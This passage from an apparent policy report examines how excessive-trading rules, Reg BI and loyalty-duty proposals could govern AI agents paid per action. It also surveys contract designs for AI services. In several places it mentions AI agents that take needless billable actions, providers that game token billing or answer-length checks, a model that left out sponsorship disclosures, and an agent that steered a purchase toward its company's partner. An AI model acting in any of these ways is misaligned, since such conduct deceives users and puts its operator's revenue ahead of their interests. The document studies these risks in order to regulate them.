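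A complaint against Krapf's old firm, Spartan Capital, suggests how much harder it is to allege fraud than excessive trading. FINRA (2026) reports that in December 2025 it accused the firm and several of its staff of widespread churning, and separately of excessive trading and breaches of Reg BI. According to FX News Group's *FINRA files complaint against Spartan Capital Securities*, the complaint alleges excessive trading in 114 accounts but churning, the fraud charge, in only 35 of them. The alleged turnover rates across the 114 accounts ranged from 5 to 184.

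With an agent, a regulator would have to look for intent among the people at the company. An engineer might be reckless if they saw that a new version traded twice as much for no benefit and released it because revenue rose. But if the extra trading came from many small choices about scores and settings, perhaps nobody knew enough to be at fault.

An agent could also trade too much because its model is inconsistent. Suppose an agent asked its model every trading day how much to hold in stocks, and moved money between a stock fund and a bond fund to match. When Bakshi and colleagues repeated a prompt, the answer shifted by 0.6 percentage points with the most consistent model and 4.2 with the least consistent. If the agent's answers shifted that much each day, its turnover rate over 250 days would be about 1.5 to 10.5, depending on the model. A real agent would probably trade less, since it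 can check what it bought the day before and may be instructed to ignore small differences. Each trade would match that day's advice, so the problem would appear only in the whole series. The broker would have committed no fraud but would struggle to show a reasonable basis for the series.

### Why control of the account no longer matters

Until 2020, FINRA's rule on excessive trading applied only if the broker controlled the account. Control could be formal, where the customer had given the broker discretion to trade, or de facto, where the customer routinely followed the broker's advice because she couldn't evaluate it. The control requirement came from fraud cases. In 1945 the SEC reasoned that a broker couldn't be guilty of overtrading in an account where the customer initiated the trades.

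By 2018 FINRA had come to believe that the control requirement protected unscrupulous brokers. To prove de facto control, customers in effect had to admit that they didn't understand the advice they had followed. FINRA also thought the requirement unnecessary, because it would still have to prove that the broker had recommended the trades, and that proof was enough to hold the right person responsible.

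When the SEC adopted Reg BI, it rejected SIFMA's request to limit the rule to accounts that the broker controls. It also rejected a request to exempt active traders, which came from Network 1 Financial Securities, where Malico later made his 350 recommendations. In March 2020 FINRA (2020) proposed removing the control requirement from its own rule to match Reg BI, and the change took effect with Reg BI that June.

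FINRA's disciplinary reports reflect the difference. In the issue that covers Malico, FINRA (2022) also describes two brokers it had charged under the older suitability standard, Terry Tzagarakis and Stephen Sullivan. FINRA states that each had de facto control because his customers routinely followed his recommendations. The entry for Malico contains no such finding.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. A former head of enforcement at FINRA thought the Malico case showed that the regulator had more latitude, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra slaps $5,000 fine on ex-broker in first Reg BI enforcement action* (2022). JD Supra's *FINRA's First Reg BI Enforcement Action* calls it the same kind of case FINRA had been bringing for decades. JD Supra's view seems right about Malico, since a ratio of 158% would have been hard to defend under either rule. The change should matter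 more where the customer takes some part in the decisions.

That describes many people who use trading agents. A customer who keeps the approval step on and approves 40 orders a month appears to be in control, and under the old rule a broker could have used that as a defence. A regulator would have had to show that she approved the orders because she couldn't judge them. Under Reg BI, the regulator only has to show that the broker's agent recommended the orders and that together they were excessive.

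Letting an agent trade without asking the customer first doesn't help the broker either. FINRA treats trades as implicitly recommended when a broker exercises discretion over an account, so the broker would find it hard to argue that the agent's trades weren't recommended.

FINRA's removal of the control requirement does little for customers of outside agents. FINRA reasoned that proof of a recommendation would identify who was responsible for the trades, but with an outside agent, the broker has probably made no recommendation.

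### An invented example of an agent that trades

An invented example illustrates the two ratios for an agent paid per action. The agent places 40 orders of $500 a month, half of them purchases. It takes 30 actions per order, such as looking up prices and reading news, and charges $0.10 an action, as Salesforce does for its workplace agents. The trades cost another 0.05% of their value, mostly for the market maker's margin.

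Purchases come to 20 × $500 × 12 = $120,000 a year. The agent's fee is 40 × 30 × $0.10 = $120 a month, or $1,440 a year. Purchases and sales together come to $240,000 a year, and 0.05% of that is $120.

| | Average equity of $10,000 | Average equity of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover rate | 12 | 24 |
| Agent's fee | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Trading costs | $120 | $120 |
| Cost-to-equity ratio, with the fee | 15.6% | 31.2% |
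| Cost-to-equity ratio, without the fee | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Both accounts have at least twice the turnover that FINRA treats as a warning sign. The larger account's cost-to-equity ratio is below 20%, but FINRA notes that ratios above 12% are generally strong evidence of excessive trading. The smaller account's ratio is well above 12%.

The agent charges $3 to place a $500 order. That fee is 0.6% of the order and 12 times what the trade itself costs, so it makes up 92% of the total cost. Because the fee is the same for an order of any size, it is hardest on people with little money.

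Without the fee, the two markers give opposite answers, because they date from a time when trades cost much more. If purchases and sales are about equal, the two ratios are related as follows:

cost-to-equity ratio = 2 × turnover rate × cost of a trade as a share of its value

A turnover rate of 6 corresponds to a cost-to-equity ratio of 20% when each trade costs about 1.7% of its value. Krapf's commissions on the biotechnology shares were similar, at roughly 2.2% each way. If each trade cost 0.05%, trading costs alone would not reach 20% of equity until the turnover rate was 200.

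A broker that charges no commission could therefore argue that a turnover rate of 12 does its customers little harm. The argument is reasonable for trading costs, but frequent trading can hurt customers in other ways, such as through the higher US tax rates on gains from shares held for a year or less. The argument fails if customers also pay an agent for every step that leads to a trade.

### Whether the agent's fee is a trading cost

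The definition of the ratio doesn't settle whether the agent's fee counts. FINRA takes the definition from a 1999 SEC decision, which refers to the return needed to pay "broker-dealer commissions and other expenses". The fee counts if "other expenses" covers whatever the customer has to pay to trade in this way, but a fee that goes to an outside developer doesn't count if the phrase covers only the broker's other charges.

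When the broker supplies the agent and charges for it, the fee should count toward the cost-to-equity ratio on either reading. Otherwise a broker could drop its commissions, charge $3 per order for "research", and report a ratio of 1.2% on the $10,000 account.

The case is harder when an outside developer charges the fee. The broker doesn't set or receive it and may not know about it. It would be odd to blame a broker for the price of a newsletter its customer reads. Many customers also pay a flat subscription for a general assistant they use for recipes and homework as well as trading. Counting all of a $20 monthly subscription would add 2.4 percentage points to the ratio on the $10,000 account, but it isn't clear how much of it should count.

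The difficulty arises because the ratio has two uses. It measures how much the trading cost the customer, so it should include the fee, which she has to earn back whoever receives it. It is also used as evidence that a company traded for its own gain, and for that purpose only the money that company receives is relevant. In the example, the developer receives $1,440 a year, while the broker receives at most part of $120. A regulator could calculate the ratio both ways, and would see that the customer has paid a great deal and that the developer, not the broker, had the motive.

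### What the two ratios would miss

An agent paid per action could split each $500 order into five $100 orders without changing the turnover rate or the trading costs. If each $100 order took 30 actions, the fee would rise to $7,200 a year. The cost-to-equity ratio on the $10,000 account would then be 73.2% with the fee included, but still 1.2% without it.

The agent could also run up a bill without trading. If it checked the portfolio seven times a day and took five actions each time, it would charge $882 over a year of 252 trading days, or 8.8% of a $10,000 account. Reg BI's duty concerns a series of transactions, so it would not apply to a year of checks without trades, even though a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% has supported a finding against a human broker.

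Software makes it easier to apply the limits before a trade is made. A broker's supervisors usually calculate the ratios after the trades. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*, part of its 2026 report on its oversight of brokers, lists automated alerts for excessive trading among effective practices. A broker with an agent could calculate the ratios before each order, and if the order would take the customer past a limit chosen for her, block it or ask her to confirm it. Because the turnover rate counts only purchases, a limit on it would never stop a customer from selling when she needed her money.

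### Agents that don't trade

An agent that books appointments or updates sales records has no account equity to compare its fees with. A $120 monthly bill might be trivial for one company and excessive for another. The closest equivalent to equity is the value of the work, which usually only the user knows. Shopping is a partial exception because the purchase has a price. Thirty actions at $0.10 each would add 7.5% to the cost of a $40 pair of shoes but only 0.3% to that of a $1,000 laptop.

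For other work, a company could track the cost per completed task, the number of actions compared with a reference run (which shows how many the task should take), or the share of actions that someone later undoes. Tracking undone actions resembles a test for in-and-out trading. No regulator seems to have adopted any of these measures for agents. Agents also have no markers like FINRA's, which grew out of decades of cases.

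In another invented example, two agents each handle the same 100 customer-service requests at $0.10 an action. The reference runs for these requests take 450 actions in total.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500 | 800 |
| Bill | $50 | $80 |
| Requests completed | 80 | 90 |
| Cost per completed request | $0.63 | $0.89 |
| Actions compared with the reference runs | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
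| Actions that changed a record | 200 | 250 |
| Share of those changes later undone | 5% | 20% |

Agent B may be the better choice even though it looks worse on every measure. If an employee has to finish each failed request at a cost of $5, Agent A's 20 failures cost $100 and bring its total to $150. Agent B's ten failures cost $50 and bring its total to $130. Agent B's extra actions were therefore worth paying for, unless the changes that had to be undone caused more than $20 in additional costs.

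Cost per completed task is the easiest of these figures for a customer to understand, and it reflects both the price and the number of actions. But someone has to decide what counts as completed. A provider could lower the figure by having its agent mark requests as solved when the user has given up, count one request as two tasks, or pass difficult requests to a person. The customer should therefore define completion and compare only tasks of similar difficulty, since a high cost is reasonable for a request that needs research in several systems.

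Comparing an agent's run with a reference run on the same task accounts for difficulty, because harder tasks have longer reference runs. If a provider used its own agent's typical run as the reference, the standard would include the unnecessary actions that agent already takes. An independent tester could instead run several agents on the task and use the median length of the successful runs.

Even then, the provider might divide one function into two, so that finding a free appointment took two billable actions instead of one. If the tester used the same functions, the reference run would grow too, so the comparison would not reveal the higher bill, but the cost per completed task would. An agent may also exceed the reference for good reasons, such as when a user changes her mind or a website fails halfway through a booking.

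The share of actions undone is harder to interpret. A coding agent that reverses a change after it fails a test is working properly, as programmers often do the same. A refund that the agent issues and an employee later cancels is more likely to be a mistake. Recording who reversed each action and how long it had stood would help tell these cases apart.

Providers could lower this figure by adding look-ups, which change nothing and so can't be undone. The calculation should therefore include only actions that change something, as the table does. Training an agent to keep the figure low is a more serious risk, because it could teach the agent to leave its own errors uncorrected.

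All of these measures need a lot of data to detect a small overrun. In the earlier example, an agent averages 20 actions when 18 would be best. If the number of actions per task has a standard deviation of 6, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting that two-action difference needs about (2.8 × 6 ÷ 2)² ≈ 71 tasks. A user who gives the agent one task a week would need about 16 months to collect that much data, while a provider that handles thousands of tasks a day could do it within an hour.

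## Disclosing, reducing or removing the conflict

Volume limits restrict an agent's trades or actions. Reg BI also regulates brokers' incentives to recommend too many trades, and how much it requires depends on who has the incentive.

### How Reg BI grades conflicts

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an interest is a conflict if it might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that is not disinterested. A broker that earns order-flow payments therefore has a conflict when its own agent recommends trades, even if the agent's underlying model receives no information about revenue. The requirements for the broker's written policies depend on the kind of conflict.

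| Kind of conflict | What the policies must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any conflict connected with a recommendation | Disclose or eliminate it | The broker earns order-flow payments on its customers' trades |
| One that tempts an individual on the broker's staff to put the broker's interest or their own first | Mitigate it, meaning reduce its effect | A representative earns a commission on each trade |
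| A limit on which products the broker recommends | Disclose it, and stop it from leading to recommendations that put the broker first | The broker recommends only funds it manages |
| Sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards tied to particular securities for a limited period | Eliminate them | A free holiday for whoever sells the most of one fund in March |

The duty to mitigate covers only conflicts that "create an incentive for a natural person" associated with the broker. Suppose a broker earns $20 on every options order and passes half of it to the representative who recommended the trade. The broker must reduce the representative's incentive to recommend options, for instance by paying representatives the same whatever the customer buys. If the broker replaces the representatives with an AI agent and keeps the whole $20, the advice can favour options as much as before, but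 no individual earns anything by giving it. Read literally, the rule then requires the broker only to disclose the conflict.

The rule's general best-interest obligation counts against this reading, because it forbids a broker to place its own interest ahead of the customer's and makes no exception for software. However, a broker satisfies this obligation by meeting the four narrower ones, so a court could decide that it imposes no further duty.

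The care obligation addresses the conflict better, because it bans putting the broker's interest first, whether that interest is the firm's or an employee's. Even if a broker tells customers that its agent favours options, it therefore can't let the agent recommend options to people they don't suit. The compliance obligation requires policies designed to prevent such recommendations, so the broker needs a way to check what the agent recommends.

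A regulator could also apply the mitigation clause to a person behind the software, since the clause doesn't require the person with the incentive to be the one who gives the advice. If a product manager's bonus rises with trading revenue, and that manager decides how often the agent reviews each portfolio, the clause arguably applies to the bonus. This argument seems untested.

The gap is therefore narrower than the words "natural person" suggest, but it matters when the bias is small. If an agent recommends 20 trades where 18 would have served the customer best, the broker could probably defend all 20 under the care obligation. A duty to mitigate would require the broker to reduce the incentive to recommend extra trades, without anyone having to prove that the last two were wrong.

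### The SEC's "eliminate or neutralize" proposal

In July 2023 the SEC, then chaired by Gary Gensler, proposed a rule that would have closed this gap. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) applied to brokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. It covered their interactions with investors through that technology, whether or not the firm had recommended anything. A firm would have had to take three steps:

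1. Identify every case in which the technology takes the firm's own interest into account, directly or indirectly, however little weight it gives that interest. The firm would have had to test the technology before first using it, before any material change, and periodically afterwards.
2. Determine whether the conflict puts the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
3. If it does, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

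The second step would have allowed many conflicts to remain. In one of the SEC's examples, a firm's software sends investors a message to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. This is a conflict because the trigger is a proxy for the firm's revenue, but the firm could keep the message if its main purpose was to stop investors from overreacting.

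An invented example shows the difference between eliminating a conflict and neutralising it. A broker's software scores funds out of 100 for each customer, then adds ten points to any fund that pays the broker. A paying fund that scores 75 will therefore beat a non-paying fund that scores 80. The broker could eliminate the conflict by dropping the ten points. Alternatively, it could neutralise the conflict with what the SEC calls a counterweight, such as a penalty for high fees that is large enough to stop the payment from deciding the outcome. To check that this worked, the broker could run the software with and without the payment data and compare the choices.

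Checking an agent by removing payment data is harder if the agent is learned. If training rewarded the model for trading revenue, there may be no payment data to remove when the agent runs. The broker would need a second version trained without that reward, which perhaps only the developer could supply. The SEC asked for comments on whether brokers that license technology should be able to rely on the developer's own analysis of it. It also wrote that a firm that cannot tell whether its technology puts the firm's interests first should generally treat the conflict as one to eliminate or neutralise.

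The commissioners had split 3–2 on the proposal. The two Republicans, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, thought existing rules were enough, and the industry mostly objected too. In InvestmentNews' *Concerns percolate about how SEC's AI proposal aligns with Reg BI* (2023), Ben Marzouk of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland complained that firms had spent years and millions of dollars complying with Reg BI and would now face a broader requirement on top of it. Another lawyer, Rich Kerr, pointed out that firms could no longer rely on disclosure and consent, and that the definition could include technology nobody thinks of as AI. The law firm Ballard Spahr asked whether the proposal was "a solution in search of a problem", since the SEC might already be able to police self-serving technology through its disclosure rules.

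Gensler replied that investors needed protection from conflicted technology even when it gave no advice or recommendation, a situation Reg BI does not cover. The SEC argued that software can spread the effects of a conflict faster and to more investors than was previously possible. It also doubted that disclosure would be enough, because the technology is complex and people may respond badly to a conflict even when they know about it.

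The critics were probably right that the definition was too broad, since it included correlation matrices, which are tables showing how closely investments move together. Whether existing disclosure rules would have been enough depends on how people behave, which experiments have tested.

The SEC, by then under Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal and 13 others, effective 17 June 2025. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, Atkins had told Congress two weeks earlier that the agency would consider how rules overlap and regulatory burdens build up. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) confirms that any future rule would need a new proposal. Even if adopted, the 2023 version would have bound only brokers and advisers, so it would not have covered a developer that is neither.

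### What disclosure does to advisers and clients

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the one Reg BI applies most widely, but in experiments it has sometimes made advice worse. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) paired 97 advisers with 97 clients. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled in. The client saw only nine dots and earned $5 for estimating the number filled in the whole grid to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Some advisers knew that the client would learn how they were paid, and others knew that the client wouldn't.

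In a second experiment, with 101 new pairs, advisers could refuse the conflict and earn $5 for an accurate guess instead.

| | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser could not refuse the conflict** | | |
| Average overstatement in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Clients who guessed correctly | 27.5% | 13.0% |
| **Adviser could refuse the conflict** | | |
| Advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
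| Average overstatement in the advice | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Clients who guessed correctly | 14% | 35% |

When advisers couldn't refuse the conflict, disclosure tripled the bias in their advice. Clients' estimates were also significantly further off, though the fall in correct guesses could be chance (p = 0.08). Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had found the same pattern and suggested that advisers who have warned a client may feel freer to look after themselves, and may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect the client to apply. Clients generally discount the advice too little. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, add that a client who learns of a conflict may trust the advice less and still feel more pressure to follow it.

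In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback on past advice or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the biased advice in those experiments was often an obvious lie, because it fell outside the range of values the adviser knew to be possible. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection applies well to trading, because an unnecessary trade is rarely an obvious lie.

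None of these experiments involved an AI agent, and the explanation about feeling freer after a warning may apply only to people. The findings about clients should carry over better. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, a visible label and a warning had little effect on how many people the chatbot persuaded. An agent may also leave the disclosure out. Maier and colleagues found that gpt-4o disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of the trials when it brought up a sponsored option. A broker would do better to have the app display the disclosure than to rely on the model to mention it.

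The second experiment is more encouraging. Disclosure helped there mainly because it led more advisers to refuse the conflict, and most of those who refused gave ethical reasons. An agent can't refuse its developer's pricing, but the developer can change it. A developer that had to print "we earn 10 cents each time our agent decides to take another step" beside every bill might prefer to charge differently. But the effect may be weaker for companies than for individuals. US brokerage firms have had to disclose payment for order flow for years, and many still accept it.

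### What happened when advisers' duties or pay changed

Evidence on stricter duties comes mostly from annuities, insurance contracts that people buy to save for retirement or provide an income. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions on more expensive annuities. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) estimates that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

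The Labor Department proposed its fiduciary rule for retirement accounts in April 2015. Between the first quarter of that year and the first quarter of 2016, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, while sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. The final rule did not come out until April 2016, so firms seem to have changed their behaviour in anticipation. Other events may have caused part of the decline, but they would also have to account for why sales of expensive annuities fell so much more than the rest.

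Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, had a better comparison, because brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty under the common law of some US states but not others. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date, they found that the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or $250 a year on $100,000. It also reduced affected firms' entry into the market by 16%.

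Bhattacharya and colleagues find that the duty had these effects in two ways. It raised every firm's fixed costs, which drove some firms out without giving the others any reason to advise better. It also improved advice directly by making bad advice more expensive to give, perhaps through lawsuits. In their simulations, making the duty even stricter would continue to improve advice.

The balance between these effects might differ for AI agents. A large developer can spread the fixed cost of compliance over millions of users, while a start-up can't, so a duty on developers could reduce competition more than it reduces the supply of advice.

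Since 31 December 2012, the UK has banned financial advisers from taking commission on new sales of retail investment products, so clients pay them agreed fees instead. A 2014 review for the UK's financial regulator found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions. But many people with small savings were unwilling to pay for advice directly, or couldn't find an adviser who would take them on. A similar ban might reduce access less if an AI agent gave the advice, because serving one more customer with software costs little.

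### Other ways to pay for an agent

If per-action pay were banned, the company would still have to charge in some other way. Su argues that a contract works as an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. A trained model's behaviour doesn't change when its developer signs a new contract, so the company has to respond by changing the agent.

In the earlier worked example, each action costs the provider 2 cents, and at a price of 10 cents per action, 18 actions are best for the user. For different kinds of pay, the table shows the number of actions that would be most profitable for the provider without leaving the user worse off than with no agent.

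| Pay | Most profitable number of actions | User's surplus | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per action | 36 | $0.00 | $2.88 |
| Flat fee of $1.80 | 2 | $0.10 | $1.76 |
| 10 cents per action, capped at $1.80 | 18 | $8.10 | $1.44 |
| 20% of the value to the user | 18 | $7.92 | $1.62 |

A flat fee removes the provider's incentive to do too much work but gives it an incentive to do too little. A real provider would lose its customers long before it cut the work to two actions, but it could use a cheaper model or check less often. A trading agent that checks less often might miss that a customer's salary has stopped. A flat fee for the agent also leaves the broker's order-flow payments in place.

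The cap does well in the table only because it matches the best number of actions for this task. On a task that needed 30 actions, the agent would have a reason to stop at 18 with the work unfinished, and on one that needed five, it could still take up to 18. Caps on use have a similar problem. *Teaming Up with AI* mentions users who complain that much of their token allowance goes to responses that hit the limit before they finish.

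Investment advisers often charge a percentage of the assets they manage, which gives them no reason to trade too much but rewards them for gathering and keeping clients' money. An AI agent paid this way might advise a customer against withdrawing $10,000 to repay an expensive loan.

Paying for results ties the company's income to what the user wants, but someone has to measure the result. *Teaming Up with AI* reports that Amazon's guidance for businesses suggests paying a recruiting agent one amount for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire. An agent paid this way might favour candidates who would accept quickly over those who would stay.

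Rewarding a trading agent's company for profit can encourage gambling. Suppose the company takes 20% of any gain and bears none of the losses. A safe strategy that earns the customer $500 pays the company $100. A gamble with equal chances of winning or losing $4,000 pays the company $400 on average, although the customer only breaks even on average before the fee. US law generally lets investment advisers charge performance fees only to wealthier clients.

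Making the provider share the cost of mistakes would reduce an agent's gambling but could make it too cautious. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* simulates a company that uses AI to produce work. Under token billing, the AI delivers 38.3 correct pieces and 61.3 defective ones. A contract that combines a share of the verified value with liability for defects cuts the defective pieces to 2.9, but it also cuts the correct ones to 19.4, because the system holds back work it is unsure about. The company still moves from a large loss to a small profit. The paper presents this as a feasible scenario, not a forecast.

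A company could also keep charging by the token and let an outsider check its bills. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed an audit that caught a provider misreporting its tokens after fewer than about 70 outputs, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider (*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*). But an accurate bill can still include steps the user didn't need.

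### A contract for customers who can leave at any time

Economists have long studied how to pay for work the payer can't observe, and some now apply this contract theory to AI. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a customer who wants an expensive model but can't see whether the provider has used a cheaper one. They show that two common ways of paying for success can fail because the customer is free to leave.

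Their figures for two older Anthropic models illustrate the problem. The expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeds 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and the cheaper one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. Suppose the customer pays a fixed price per success and leaves after the first one. The provider collects that price exactly once, whichever model it uses, so only its costs differ. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, which gives these costs per success:

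- Expensive model: 27.03 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 44.3
- Cheaper model: 8.05 ÷ 0.50 = 16.1

The provider keeps about 28 more by using the cheaper model. A higher price wouldn't change this, because the provider would collect it with either model.

The customer could instead pay only if every attempt succeeds. For a contract of fixed length, this secures good work at the lowest expected payment. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure, so the provider never gets paid and uses its cheapest model.

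The solution is to base the payment on the whole record of successes and failures, using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that record with the cheaper model divided by its probability with the expensive one. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. After eight successes and two failures it is about 0.33, so the record is about three times as likely if the provider kept its promise. After five of each it is 1.28, which points slightly towards the cheaper model. The provider should therefore earn more when the ratio is low.

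The ratio also behaves well when the customer can leave at any time. If the provider uses the expensive model, each attempt multiplies the ratio on average by

0.61 × (0.50/0.61) + 0.39 × (0.50/0.39) = 1

The average therefore stays at 1, and no rule for when to leave can change it if the contract has a maximum length. If the provider uses the cheaper model, the same calculation gives about 1.05, so the ratio tends to rise by about 5% per attempt. Velasevic and colleagues prove that a test based on this ratio gives the contract with the smallest maximum payment that makes honesty worthwhile, whatever rule the customer follows for leaving. The maximum payment has to be larger if the promised model costs more or if the two models are harder to tell apart.

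If the provider is paid according to a test of the agent's work instead of per action, it has no reason to add unnecessary actions. But it has a reason to improve whatever the test measures and neglect the rest. For a trading agent, a week's profit would be a poor test because it depends so much on luck. Checking whether each trade stayed within the customer's limits would be a clearer test, though an agent could pass it by hardly trading.

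Good tests also cost money. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, describe a case in which good work is worth 2 to the user and costs the provider 1, but checking it costs another 1, so the user gains nothing. They propose starting with a cheap check and paying for a thorough one only when the first result calls for it. In one experiment with older OpenAI models, the cheap check was the length of the answer. Under the best contract, the user paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks, and inspected short answers, paying $0.47 for good ones. According to *Teaming Up with AI*, the user did 14% better than with the best simpler contract. But the calculation assumes that each model's answers keep their usual length, so a provider that padded a cheap model's answers could collect the $0.03 every time, much as it can under token billing.

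Finely tuned contracts are also fragile. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the provider can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a cost of 1, or make a high effort at a cost of 2. Moderate effort produces a result worth 7 half the time, and high effort does so five times in six; otherwise the result is worth 1. The best contract pays 3 for the top result and nothing for the other, which leaves the user with 3.5 on average. If the user misjudged the costs slightly and offered 2.9, the provider would switch to moderate effort and the user's average gain would fall to 2.55. Paying the provider half the value of the result would leave the user with 3 on average, and the user could write that contract without knowing the odds of each result.

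A large company could negotiate terms like these with an AI provider, but a retail investor who pays $20 a month would have to accept whatever pricing the developer or broker offers.

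## Proposals to put a duty of loyalty on developers

Reg BI applies to brokers, and the Investment Advisers Act applies to a developer only if what its agent does counts as investment advice. Neither covers an agent that shops or updates sales records. Several proposals would cover such agents by creating a duty of loyalty, the part of fiduciary duty that forbids putting one's own interest ahead of the other person's. Any such proposal must first specify who would owe the duty.

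### Why the software can't owe the duty

An AI agent is not a legal person. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on agency law, points out that an AI agent can't make a contract, own property or lose a licence. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), adds that it has no assets to pay a judgment. If a shopping agent cost a user $25 by choosing the more expensive of two sellers, and a court ordered the agent to repay her, she would have nobody to collect from.

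The threat of losing money would not make an AI agent more loyal, even if a legislature gave the agent legal personhood and a bank account. Human agents behave partly because they fear for their income, reputation and freedom. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a trained model has no similar fears for liability to act on. Only the people who train and configure the model can change what it does, so a penalty has to reach them to have any effect.

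### Why agency law may not bind the developer

US courts have long dealt with disloyalty through the common law of agency, which judges developed case by case. An agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting only for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a buyer who will pay $10,000 for 100 widgets and sends an agent to get them. The agent pays a seller only $9,000, charges the buyer the full $10,000 and pockets the other $1,000. This breaches the duty of loyalty, even though the buyer got what she asked for at a price she had accepted.

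Riedl and Desai then apply the duty to an AI agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the law.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. A user who tells ChatGPT what to buy can't tell OpenAI how to train it. Cheong and colleagues add that control is spread across the model, its hidden instructions, its tools and its safety filters, most of which the user can neither see nor change. The user also often has no contract with the company that trained the model.

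Whether a company is its user's agent also depends largely on what it has offered to do. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, a chatbot that only looks up cheap flights creates no agency relationship, because it does nothing that affects anyone else. An airline's own booking agent works for the airline, so the traveller is the other party to the deal. The paper's clearest case of agency is an invented firm, LitAI, which offers to represent new writers and uses AI to pitch their books to publishers. LitAI is the writers' agent, and the AI is its tool. But LitAI could still use its terms of service to narrow its duties and cap its liability.

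Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, is more optimistic about existing principles. A relationship can become fiduciary as it develops, if one party undertakes, perhaps only by implication, to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on this. Lange argues that a developer gives this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as working for the user and invites her to depend on it. A general assistant that someone has used for months, with her own instructions and personal details, would qualify, but a tool she used once probably wouldn't. A court could adopt this reasoning without new legislation, though Lange offers it mainly as a guide to how developers should organise themselves, not as a basis for lawsuits.

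### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create the duty by statute. It would bind both developers and deployers, and would require at least four things of them:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship with an outside company that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
2. Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
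3. Use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions or acts in sensitive fields such as finance.

A company would owe the duty only while its agent was acting with authority a user had delegated, and only within that task. The model is ERISA, the 1974 law on US workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer owes the duty when it invests the pension fund's money, but not when it decides how generous the pension will be. Similarly, OpenAI would owe a duty while ChatGPT booked a user's flight but not while it explained how jet engines work. The brief proposes starting with healthcare and finance, where companies already balance duties to patients and clients against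 duties to shareholders.

The consent requirement could change agentic trading a great deal if it applied to each order, because Robinhood could no longer let customers turn approvals off. Little would change if a customer could consent once, when she opened the account. Genasci Smith and colleagues name financial services as a field where an agent should get consent before it acts, though they don't want a person to approve everything an agent does, since that would defeat the agent's purpose.

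The four obligations deal better with commissions than with pay per action. A developer that took a share of a broker's order-flow payments would have to disclose it and stop it from distorting the agent's choices. But a price of 10 cents per action involves no outside company and doesn't steer the user to any particular product. The user knows the price but can't tell whether the agent needed its last two actions. The general duty to act in her interest would have to cover unnecessary actions.

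In a 1987 pension-law case, a federal appeals court wrote that a company can become a fiduciary over its own pay if its contract gives it control over the factors that determine how much it is paid. A developer has much the same control if it charges per action and its agent decides how many actions to take.

### The AI AGENT Act

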